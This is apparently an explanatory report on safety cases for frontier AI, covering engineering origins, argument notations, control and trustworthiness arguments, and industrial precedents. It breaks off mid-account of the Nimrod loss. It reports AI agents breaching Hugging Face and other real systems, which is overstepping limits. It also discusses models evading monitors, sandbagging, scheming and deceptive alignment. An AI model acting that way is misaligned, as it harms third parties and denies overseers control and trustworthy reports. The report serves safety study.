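# Safety cases for advanced AI: what they must demonstrate, and whether a method for writing them exists

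## What a safety case is and how the idea reached AI companies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft, railways and medical equipment, and in several of these fields a regulator must accept the case before the system may operate. The practice began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Since 2024, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, have begun to describe their safety work in the same terms.

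Manufacturers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate that a product was safe by showing that it followed prescribed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s brought this approach into question, since a firm could obey every rule without ever examining what might go wrong with its plant as a whole. Under a safety case, reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

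### The definition, phrase by phrase

The usual definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which governs the safety of equipment that Britain's armed forces buy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is "safe for a given application ...".

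A safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues exclude a collection of safety information alone, or a checklist of good practices that a developer has followed, because neither explains why the information shows that the system is safe enough. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" may be true, but it describes a process, and the writer still has to explain what follows from it.

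The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a guide for its project teams, accepts five kinds of evidence: factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental. It also calls for evidence about people and organisations, showing that staff in key roles were competent, that the safety management system runs as described, and that the safety requirements came from a thorough analysis, because even perfect results would not be enough if the requirements were wrong.

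"Compelling, comprehensible and valid" are separate demands, and an argument can meet one without meeting another. A fluent argument may convince a hurried reader even though it is invalid, and a valid argument may run to so many volumes that nobody on the approving board comprehends it.

Even a safe system carries some risk. The ministry asks project teams to show that every identified risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle of British safety regulation. ALARP allows the person responsible for a risk to stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Acceptable risk is the level that the responsible decision-maker or regulator has agreed to tolerate. In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues call the risk from an AI system unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year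 of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

The definition's closing words, about application and environment, set the scope of the case. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) draws on doctoral training among safety engineers at the University of York and describes the first step as drawing a system boundary between what the case covers and what it treats as the surrounding environment. If engineers draw the boundary too tightly, nobody is responsible for some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they must answer for things they cannot control. They then state the conditions under which the system will operate, and they usually confine the case to harm from intended use, excluding deliberate abuse. An AI company can hardly exclude abuse, since one of the chief worries about frontier models is that they might help someone build a biological weapon.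 It also cannot describe the operating conditions very narrowly when millions of people may use the same model for their own purposes.

Strictly, the safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, and the document people circulate is a safety case report, which summarises the case at one date. The ministry expects work on the case to start when a project is still a concept and to continue through design and manufacture into service, with a new report before steps such as user trials and production. A project may sometimes pass one of these steps with gaps in its case. The responsible official then attaches caveats, such as limits on how people may use the equipment, and has to work out who needs to know about the limits, how to enforce them, and whether they might interact to increase the risk.

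### A small example

Suppose an engineer has to show that a passenger lift will not drop the people in it. Much simplified, the case is a tree with one claim at the top:

- Top claim: when it carries up to eight people in this office building, the lift poses no unacceptable risk of a fatal fall.
  - Argument: the car falls only if its ropes part and the emergency brake then fails to grip the rails, so it is enough to establish the two claims below.
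  - Claim: the ropes will hold a full car.
    - Evidence: the maker's load tests, and a calculation that any one of the four ropes could carry the car alone.
  - Claim: if the ropes do part, the brake will stop the car.
    - Evidence: a drop test with a full load, and the service record of the same brake in other buildings.

In an invented example, the ropes break once in 10,000 years and the brake fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the two failures are independent, the car falls once in 10 million years. A reviewer then notices that the lift shaft is damp, so rust could weaken both the ropes and the brake. If rust is what breaks the ropes, and it also disables the brake half the time, the car falls once in 20,000 years, which is 500 times as often. No test result in the tree has been shown to be false, but the argument combining them wrongly assumed that the failures were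 independent. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater, and the engineer has to answer it, perhaps with a corrosion survey and a new branch of the tree.

The scope of the case matters just as much. If the tenants start moving office safes in the lift, the case no longer applies, even though the lift itself hasn't changed.

Engineers draw such trees in two main notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the labels in the example. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls the claims goals, the arguments strategies and the evidence solutions. A solution must point to data or results, never to a further claim. Both notations are in regular use. *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK government manual on safety cases for military aircraft, includes a CAE example, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a case in GSN. The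 diagrams can also record dependence between systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests arguing that system A operates safely on the assumption that system B is in a certain configuration.

A diagram helps mainly by exposing gaps in the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published template for an AI safety case for such a gap. It places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument explaining why that evidence should be enough.

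### How it differs from other safety documents

AI companies already publish a good deal about safety, and almost any of it could be mistaken for a safety case. A test report, for example, records what testers did to a system and what happened. In a safety case, it is evidence at the bottom of the tree, like the drop test. Feakins and colleagues make a comparison with aerospace, where a system is fit to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. The fact that it did not crash in testing is only one part of the argument.

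A system card is the document a company publishes alongside a new model, describing the model's capabilities, the tests it went through and the measures against misuse. Much of this would serve as evidence in a safety case, and some of it hints at an argument. But the company does not have to state a top claim or explain why these tests were sufficient.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safety measures. OpenAI (2026) describes its own, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from advanced AI. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, such policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment when the developer's measures cannot manage the risk. A framework applies to everything the company builds, whereas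 a safety case concerns one system in one setting. A company can use a safety case to show that a particular model meets its framework, but Buhl and colleagues think a safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below its capability thresholds is safe enough to deploy. A company could therefore follow its framework fully without having a safety case.

The risk report comes closest to a safety case. In this long document, a company assesses the severe risks of its models and explains why it judges them acceptable, so the report contains an argument with a conclusion. Whether it amounts to a safety case depends on how closely the company ties each claim to evidence, how exactly it states the scope, and whether it answers the defeaters that a hostile reader would raise. It also depends on what happens to the document afterwards. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe,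 the developer writes the case and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it before a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator, decides whether to go ahead.

### From safety engineering to AI companies

The idea entered AI in earnest in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), proposed a framework for justifying the safety of advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four categories, the simplest being that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then named the AI Safety Institute, started a research programme on safety cases and began hiring machine-learning scientists for it. AISI judged that nobody could yet build a full case for risks such as loss of human control, so it planned to write "sketches", detailed guesses at parts of a case for models more advanced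 than any that existed. The paper by Buhl and colleagues followed in October from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Some time after AISI launched its programme, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote on its behalf, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that they "can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They listed how to word the top claim among the open problems.

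Meanwhile, companies had put the term, or a similar one, into their frameworks. AISI noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind had made a "safety case with red team validation" one of its levels of protection (a red team is a group that tries to break a system's defences), and that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for more dangerous models. In an affirmative case, according to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company would identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's researchers conceded in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (November 2024) that it was not yet obvious how to rule out certain threats once AI systems had sophisticated strategic abilities.

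Earlier work on safety cases for AI had mostly concerned the decision to deploy a finished model. In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI applied the idea to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the accompanying guidelines did not cover deployment, whether inside the company or to the public. By November 18, OpenAI's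 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company said it had already introduced.

Opinions differ on whether anyone knows how to write a sound safety case for an AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues say that safety-critical engineering already has an established method, and that AI developers can carry much of it over. A second view is that companies can build the method while they use it. This is in the spirit of Karnofsky (2024), who urged them in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* to adopt imperfect risk practices early and keep revising them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

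## What a case for a powerful AI system has to show

Clymer and colleagues adapted a six-step procedure for AI safety cases from the failure analysis engineers use for conventional machines. Buhl and colleagues cover much of the same ground under the headings of scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Taken together, the two accounts give the developer of a powerful AI system eight tasks: choose the decision the case will support, draw the system boundary, name the unacceptable outcomes, set the acceptable risk, list the routes to each outcome, argue that no route remains open, answer the defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and state what would void the case.

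### Three decisions, three top claims

A company makes at least three decisions about a powerful model: whether to continue training it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one of these stages to the next and relies on different protections at each.

During training, the top claim might be "continuing this run in this computing cluster poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe". The public cannot use the model yet, so the danger comes mainly from what the model itself does. The company can't rely much on the model behaving well, because training is still shaping its behaviour. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The claim also has to cover the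 model at the end of the run, which may have abilities that the model tested at the start lacked.

Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs access to real code and tools, so the company has to remove some of that containment. The top claim becomes "using this model inside the company poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe". The company knows who the users are, so malicious strangers are less of a concern, and the main worry is that the model will evade the people supervising it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly applies the company's risk assessment to models deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

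A claim that a model is safe to release has to hold even when users lie about their purposes, share jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), or connect the model to software the developer has never seen. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the claim has to hold indefinitely, because nobody can recall the copies.

None of these claims implies the others. A model that is safe in a sealed cluster may be dangerous when connected to the internet. A model that is safe for public use behind filters may be dangerous inside the company if staff run it without them and let it work on its own successor.

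How early a company needs a safety case depends on what its model can do. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, also needs them during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found preliminary evidence in August that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it looked for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended.

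### Boundary, outcomes and acceptable risk

Clymer and colleagues define the system as the "AI macrosystem", which includes every running copy of the model, possibly millions, along with the surrounding software, the contractors who review suspicious outputs, and the procedures for restricting access. Everything else is the setting, and the developer has to state and defend its assumptions about it. For example, a developer that assumes outsiders cannot steal the weights might hire auditors to test its security by attacking it. The case covers a fixed period, the deployment window, after which the developer must apply again.

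Many companies build products on a model that another firm maintains, which makes it harder to keep the boundary of the system fixed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may change the model without notice. They add that prompts, tools and connected databases shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it.

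The developer then has to turn "this system will not cause a catastrophe" into a list of outcomes specific enough to argue about. Clymer and colleagues give the example "all AI system weights will remain on lab servers." The list matters because the rest of the case deals only with the outcomes on it.

The next step is to set the acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a 0.1% chance, over the deployment window, of a catastrophe such as thousands of deaths. If the window lasts a year, that is 10,000 times the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use in their sketch. Neither group recommends its number, but the gap is large enough that the same model could pass under one and fail badly under the other. Clymer and colleagues would also set stricter probability limits for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do with a grid of five likelihood levels and five severity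 levels.

### Listing the routes

For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers start from the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and study past disasters like the NotPetya malware attack. Developers then specify who might attack, from novices to the most persistent professional groups, and what tools and skills each would need.

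The model may also be the attacker. Clymer and colleagues distinguish what one subsystem, such as a single agent and its monitors, could do alone from what many could do together. Thousands of copies might launch cyberattacks at once and leave the developer no time to respond. They might also threaten to stop running hospitals or power grids that depend on them, or combine knowledge that no single copy has.

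The number of copies also complicates the arithmetic. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 subsystems and a probability of one in a million each, that comes to about one in 1,000. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because a developer who catches a failed attempt can react to it. Suppose the company will shut down every copy the first time it catches one misbehaving. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before the company catches one, and if attempts are independent and continue until one or the other happens, the probability is

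P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)].

If 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches 49%, a model that keeps trying will succeed before it is caught 2% of the time. The developer multiplies this by the probability that the model makes any serious attempt. But attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the defences that improves its chances next time.

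### Four ways to close a route

For each route to harm, the developer needs a reason why the harm will not happen. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of reason and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service credibly vouches for its safety (deference).

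To make an inability argument, the developer must show that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team lists the strategies an attacker might use and designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that anyone capable of the real attack should be able to complete. The system must fail these tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) to perform them. The developer must also show that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the system had it, that the system will remain incapable throughout the deployment window, and that the red team is about as resourceful as the real attackers. If the system fails even much easier versions of the tasks, the developer has a margin of safety against later improvements. The great advantage of this argument is that it still holds if the model is stolen.

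Inability is also the first of the four arguments to fail as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues think it would fail for systems able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in a large economy. Such systems could probably earn money and copy themselves across the internet, and would likely have other dangerous abilities. A model can become capable of one kind of harm long before that point, so a developer may lose the argument for cyberattacks, for example, while it still holds for biological weapons.

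The developer can then turn to a safeguards argument, which Clymer and colleagues call control. It must show that neither users nor the model can get past the measures around the model, and it usually has to assume that nobody steals the weights, because a thief could run the model without those measures. In a narrower sense, AI control means designing the safeguards to hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. A safeguards argument also works only up to a certain level of capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that it depends on a red team finding attacks at least as good as the model's own, a claim that becomes hard to defend once the model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

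In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but would not. The developer has to show that the model behaves well wherever people can reliably check, and that it will continue to do so in deployment. The second part is much harder to show, because a rare input among millions of conversations may trigger behaviour that no test revealed, and a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them.

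Clymer and colleagues suggest building in redundancy, for example by having several watchdog models check each of an agent's actions, so that a catastrophe would require them all to fail together. The developer must then rule out possible causes of joint failure. The models may share blind spots from similar training data, a single jailbreak may work on all of them, or they may all defect at the same opportunity. Clymer and colleagues rate even a good argument of this kind as only moderately strong, because it is hard to know whether the list of causes is complete. They expected trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems to need fundamental research advances, and Westover objects that nobody knows how to supply the missing step.

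The last option is deference, in which capable AI advisers judge that another system is safe. The developer must show that the advisers' judgment is at least as good as that of the human decision-makers, and that they report it honestly. It can check their judgment against their record on questions that people can answer for themselves, but it needs a trustworthiness argument to show that they are honest. The hardest part of the case is therefore about the advisers instead of the system being judged, which helps if the advisers are easier to vouch for. Clymer and colleagues imagine a chain in which each generation of trusted models helps people assess a slightly more capable one.

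### Defeaters and expiry

Once a developer has finished its argument, other people still have to try to refute it. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that decision-makers read the strongest objections alongside the developer's argument. Some objections lead to another test or a new safeguard. Others require the developer to narrow its main claim, for example from general release to one application.

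The developer also has to say when the case lapses. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. The developer must write a new case once either allowance is exceeded. A newly discovered jailbreak could also trigger a revision. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to keep checking the numbers the case depends on. If the case assumes that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, for instance, someone should measure the actual rate after release.

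### A worked example: inability to help with cyberattacks

The most detailed early example comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose cyberattacks because the near-term danger was relatively well established, and inability because it was the simplest argument and the one that developers already relied on, often without stating it. Their template supports a decision to release a model. In simplified form it looks like this, with a dagger (†) against the inferences that carry most weight:

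- Top claim: releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Argument: every cyberattack is either of a known kind or of a new kind, so it is enough to establish the two claims below.
  - Claim: new kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk.
    - Evidence†: plans to watch for such attacks, revise the case and take the model offline quickly.
  - Claim: known kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk.
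    - Argument†: if the model cannot help with the easiest harmful attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
    - Claim: the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      - Argument†: a model that fails suitable proxy tasks would also fail to give that help in reality.
      - Claim: the model scores below the apprentice threshold on two sets of hacking exercises.
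        - Argument†: the scores reflect everything the model can do.
        - Evidence: the test results, an independent review of them, and records of the testers' efforts to draw out the model's abilities.

"Unacceptable" has no numerical definition. Goemans and colleagues thought that deriving a probability of catastrophe from test scores would suggest more precision than anyone could yet achieve.

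The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them instantly by checking whether the player has the string. One set tests whether the model can find a weakness, for example by identifying the faulty file and then the faulty lines of code, and the other tests whether it can exploit one.

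The argument from the easiest attacks saves the developer from testing every combination of attacker, method and target. It works only if difficulty for people is a good guide to difficulty for models. A model might be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, yet save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related gap: AI might increase the number of attacks without making any attacker more skilled.

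To judge the risk of real attacks from the exercises, the developer needs to know how a real apprentice would score. Experiments with people are the best way to find out, but volunteers in a study don't have the motives or constraints of criminals. Evaluators may also be tempted to pick tasks that the model does badly on, since failure supports releasing it. The template requires evidence that the tasks and the thresholds are each suitable, but assumes without evidence that nothing else about the exercises matters.

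A low score may also reflect poor testing. Testers should try many prompts, give the model tools and fine-tune it, stopping only when further effort brings little improvement. Even then, a hostile state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities and train the model better than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues would set the threshold low to compensate. They also considered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but judged it very unlikely for the models of 2024.

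The branch on new kinds of attack is the weakest, because it lacks the linking argument whose absence Feakins and colleagues criticize. The plans describe what the developer would do after a new attack appeared. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters and leave them for others to answer: the harm could spread faster than anyone responds, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

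The template was only a proof of concept. Several AISI researchers helped write it, and AISI notes that a full case would also need arguments about the organisation and its staff, similar to those the UK Ministry of Defence requires.

The cyber abilities of current models have since undercut the template's main claim. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative. That description no longer holds, because an unreleased OpenAI model has breached Hugging Face. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A developer can hardly argue that a model able to do this falls short of an apprentice, so for such models the lower branches of the tree would now support the opposite conclusion.

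The breaches also fall outside the scope of the template, which covers human attackers using a released model. These models acted without a human attacker, and OpenAI's had not been released. A safety case for such a model would need a branch covering attacks by the model itself, and the developer would need separate cases for training and internal use.

Much of the structure is still useful, because the lists of attackers, methods and targets also describe what safeguards have to withstand. The earlier defeaters still apply too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern, so a safeguards argument for Astra would have to show that the model could not do catastrophic damage in that time.

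### A broader taxonomy from 2026

The cyber template covers one kind of argument about one kind of harm. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of an AI safety case into types that a developer can combine.

| Part of the case | Types that Lee and colleagues distinguish |
|---|---|
| Claims | The system is safe outright, or as safe as something else; it is safe within stated limits; it is safe because its capabilities are limited |
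| Arguments | Layers of protection work together; the system is no worse than a baseline; the estimated risk is below a threshold; engineers have explained and fixed the cause of a failure; the system cannot exceed certain limits; it follows recognised standards |
| Evidence | Tests and user studies; comparative benchmarks; risk models; expert judgment; formal proofs; records from real use; analysis of the model's internal workings |

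The four types of argument from Clymer and colleagues each give a reason why a catastrophe will not happen. Lee and colleagues instead classify arguments by the form of their reasoning, and they allow their categories to overlap. This makes their taxonomy wider, and it suits everyday systems that Clymer and colleagues did not have in mind. However, it has no category for deference to AI advisers, and it puts a model that lacks an ability and a model trained to refuse under the same heading, as "intrinsic" limits. The distinction matters for dangerous models because a jailbreak can overcome a refusal but not the lack of an ability.

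Two of the added argument types, including arguments from standards, need care when the harm is catastrophic. An argument from standards can rest on the premise that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks", which is what a sceptical reviewer would want the developer to prove.

The other is the argument that a system is no worse than a baseline. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people scoring bids for public contracts. Across 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8%, against a limit of 5%. The two-person process is a reasonable baseline because the government already accepts it. A frontier developer that compares a new model with its last one doesn't have an accepted baseline unless somebody has shown that the last one was safe.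 Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims in the literature often omit whether anyone had assured the baseline. They also found that no more than a tenth of the studies tied their claims to monitoring after deployment, which a developer needs to notice when a safety case no longer holds.

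## The view that the method exists and can be carried over

Very different industries use safety cases for systems that can kill people when they fail. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, regard the method as independent of the technology and think developers of frontier AI can use it too. Safety engineers already accept qualitative reasoning where they cannot calculate a probability, and their cases often have to deal with uncertainty. The York researchers therefore do not think the novelty of AI calls for a new method.

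Researchers at the institutes that brought safety cases into AI are more cautious, and think the general form is ready to use though much of the content remains to be worked out. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), writing for AISI, argue in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies made in 2024. Buhl and her colleagues at GovAI cite the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as a reason to try them on frontier models.

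Feakins and colleagues reply that AI researchers have borrowed the form of safety cases but little of the method. The record of other industries supports AI safety cases only if AI developers use the same techniques, not just the name and the diagrams.

### What the York critics would change

Their main complaint is that Clymer and colleagues start too late, by concentrating on the decision to deploy a finished model. A safety case written at that point tends to argue that the developer has looked for problems and found none. Under the established method, concern about biological weapons would already have influenced the choice of training data. Before adopting a new model architecture, managers would have asked whether it would make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

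Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues that developers write a separate safety case for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The stages of development affect one another, so separate cases could miss a danger that arises from their interaction. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026, which would require safety documentation before a training run continues, addresses the complaint about timing but not this one. A company that needs different top claims for training, internal use and release could still keep a single record of hazards for all three.

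The York group would also start the analysis from hazards. Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. AI researchers usually start from a catastrophe, which Clymer and colleagues define by thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how that approach would treat goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a goal that differs from the one they intended. Goal misspecification is a well-known hazard, and it would be odd to recognise it only once somebody could foresee deaths or damage on that scale.

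Feakins and colleagues also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture and training practices matter only for systems of low capability. Feakins and colleagues think such arguments probably matter more for highly capable systems, because a company with an opaque and powerful model depends more on its staff to notice and report trouble.

Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a case against the system, and Feakins and colleagues answer that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases. But the proposal the ministry rejected, which came out of a 2009 inquiry into a military air crash, was to rename and refocus the developer's own safety case. The ministry's decision has little bearing on whether a second document arguing against the system would help.

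In place of the current approach, Feakins and colleagues propose ordinary risk management. The developer eliminates a hazard if it can, and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. It records each hazard and each action in a hazard log, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains. They illustrate this with a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

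- The model has the ability because its pretraining data covered the relevant science, and the data is too vast for the developer to remove all of it.
- The developer trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests, but this training is imperfect.
- To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
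- The risk owner decides whether to accept the result, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

They then draw a safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events beneath this goal: help with such weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

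The example specifies who should do what and when, but not how much risk any of the measures removes. Feakins and colleagues come closest to quantifying this when they cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But the developer would still need an argument connecting the rate of bad behaviour in tests to the probability of catastrophe.

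Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify, that many of the quantitative methods may not work on systems this unpredictable, and that AI has no industry standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. They also observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm seems infinite, and so does the risk. They respond with the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". This doesn't solve the problem, because no finite effort is grossly disproportionate if it reduces an infinite risk, so somebody still has to choose a finite limit.

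### What maturity means in other industries

A mature method comes with standards. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that the European standard EN 50129 requires safety cases for railway systems and that ISO 26262 requires them for cars. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds international guidance on radioactive waste. ISO 26262 also sets integrity levels, which tie the rigour required of a component to the risk it must control. Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in the capability levels that AI companies use to trigger safeguards, but each company sets its own levels.

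Standards also help engineers decide how much argument is enough. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) describes the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb from a British defence standard. The less familiar the problem and the solution, the more extensive the argument and evidence must be, and the more independent the scrutiny. Unlike a passenger lift, a frontier model is unfamiliar on both counts, so under this rule its developer should face a heavier burden than most of the industries that use safety cases today.

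Nuclear engineers start writing a safety case while they can still change the design. Rolls-Royce SMR's *E3S Case Chapter 15*, part of the safety case for a small reactor, presents the arguments and evidence available so far, and the company plans to add more as the design advances. Regulators can also examine a case at this stage. An inspector at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), assessing the proposed UK HPR1000 reactor, found that the developer had justified most of the barriers meant to stop a fault from spreading between parts of the plant. For the others, the inspector accepted further analysis and identified work for the next stage of design. The inspector also explained why the remaining shortfalls did not undermine the conclusion.

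The case also has to remain useful once the system is running. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends three linked arguments, covering how the design controls each hazard, why the evidence deserves confidence, and what operators must do. Operators can then find the claims that depend on their actions without reading the rest. At an AI company, the operators would include the staff who answer monitoring alerts.

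Finally, somebody competent has to challenge the case and be able to reject it. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the GSN method at York, warned in 2008 that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody who can criticise one. Wilkinson, who helped to regulate North Sea oil and gas in the 1990s, thinks the quality, status and pay of a regulator's staff affect how well the system works (*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). Frontier AI has few assessors with comparable experience.

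### Piper Alpha and the move to safety cases offshore

On July 6, 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. Night-shift workers had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The British government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead an inquiry, and he recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992.

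Wilkinson explains why Cullen did not simply ask for better rules. Technology was changing too quickly for rule-makers to keep up, and detailed rules might have prevented companies from adopting safer designs. The installations also varied enormously, from floating drilling rigs to steel platforms fixed to the seabed, and even platforms that looked alike usually had different equipment. With safety cases, each company had to examine its own installation and defend its conclusions to a regulator. Cullen thought fixed rules were necessary too, so he kept some.

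The same reasoning suits frontier AI, where the technology changes faster than it did offshore and every company builds its systems differently. But Cullen could assume that engineers understood how gas leaks, ignites and spreads, and nobody yet understands the causes of model misbehavior that well.

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), could refuse a case but did not need to. By the end of November 1995, it had accepted all 225 cases for existing installations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE accepted many of them only after the companies had committed to major improvements, so the threat of refusal seems to have been enough to secure those commitments.

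Reading safety cases took up a lot of the regulator's time. When the government revised the regulations in 2005, HSE wanted to move a significant share of its resources from assessing cases to inspecting installations, which it expected to do more for safety.

### Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

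The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot duct, in a bay with no fire-suppression system. The danger had built up over decades, as the manufacturers fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The aircraft had a safety case, as regulations introduced in 2002 required. Work on it began in 2001 and ended in 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

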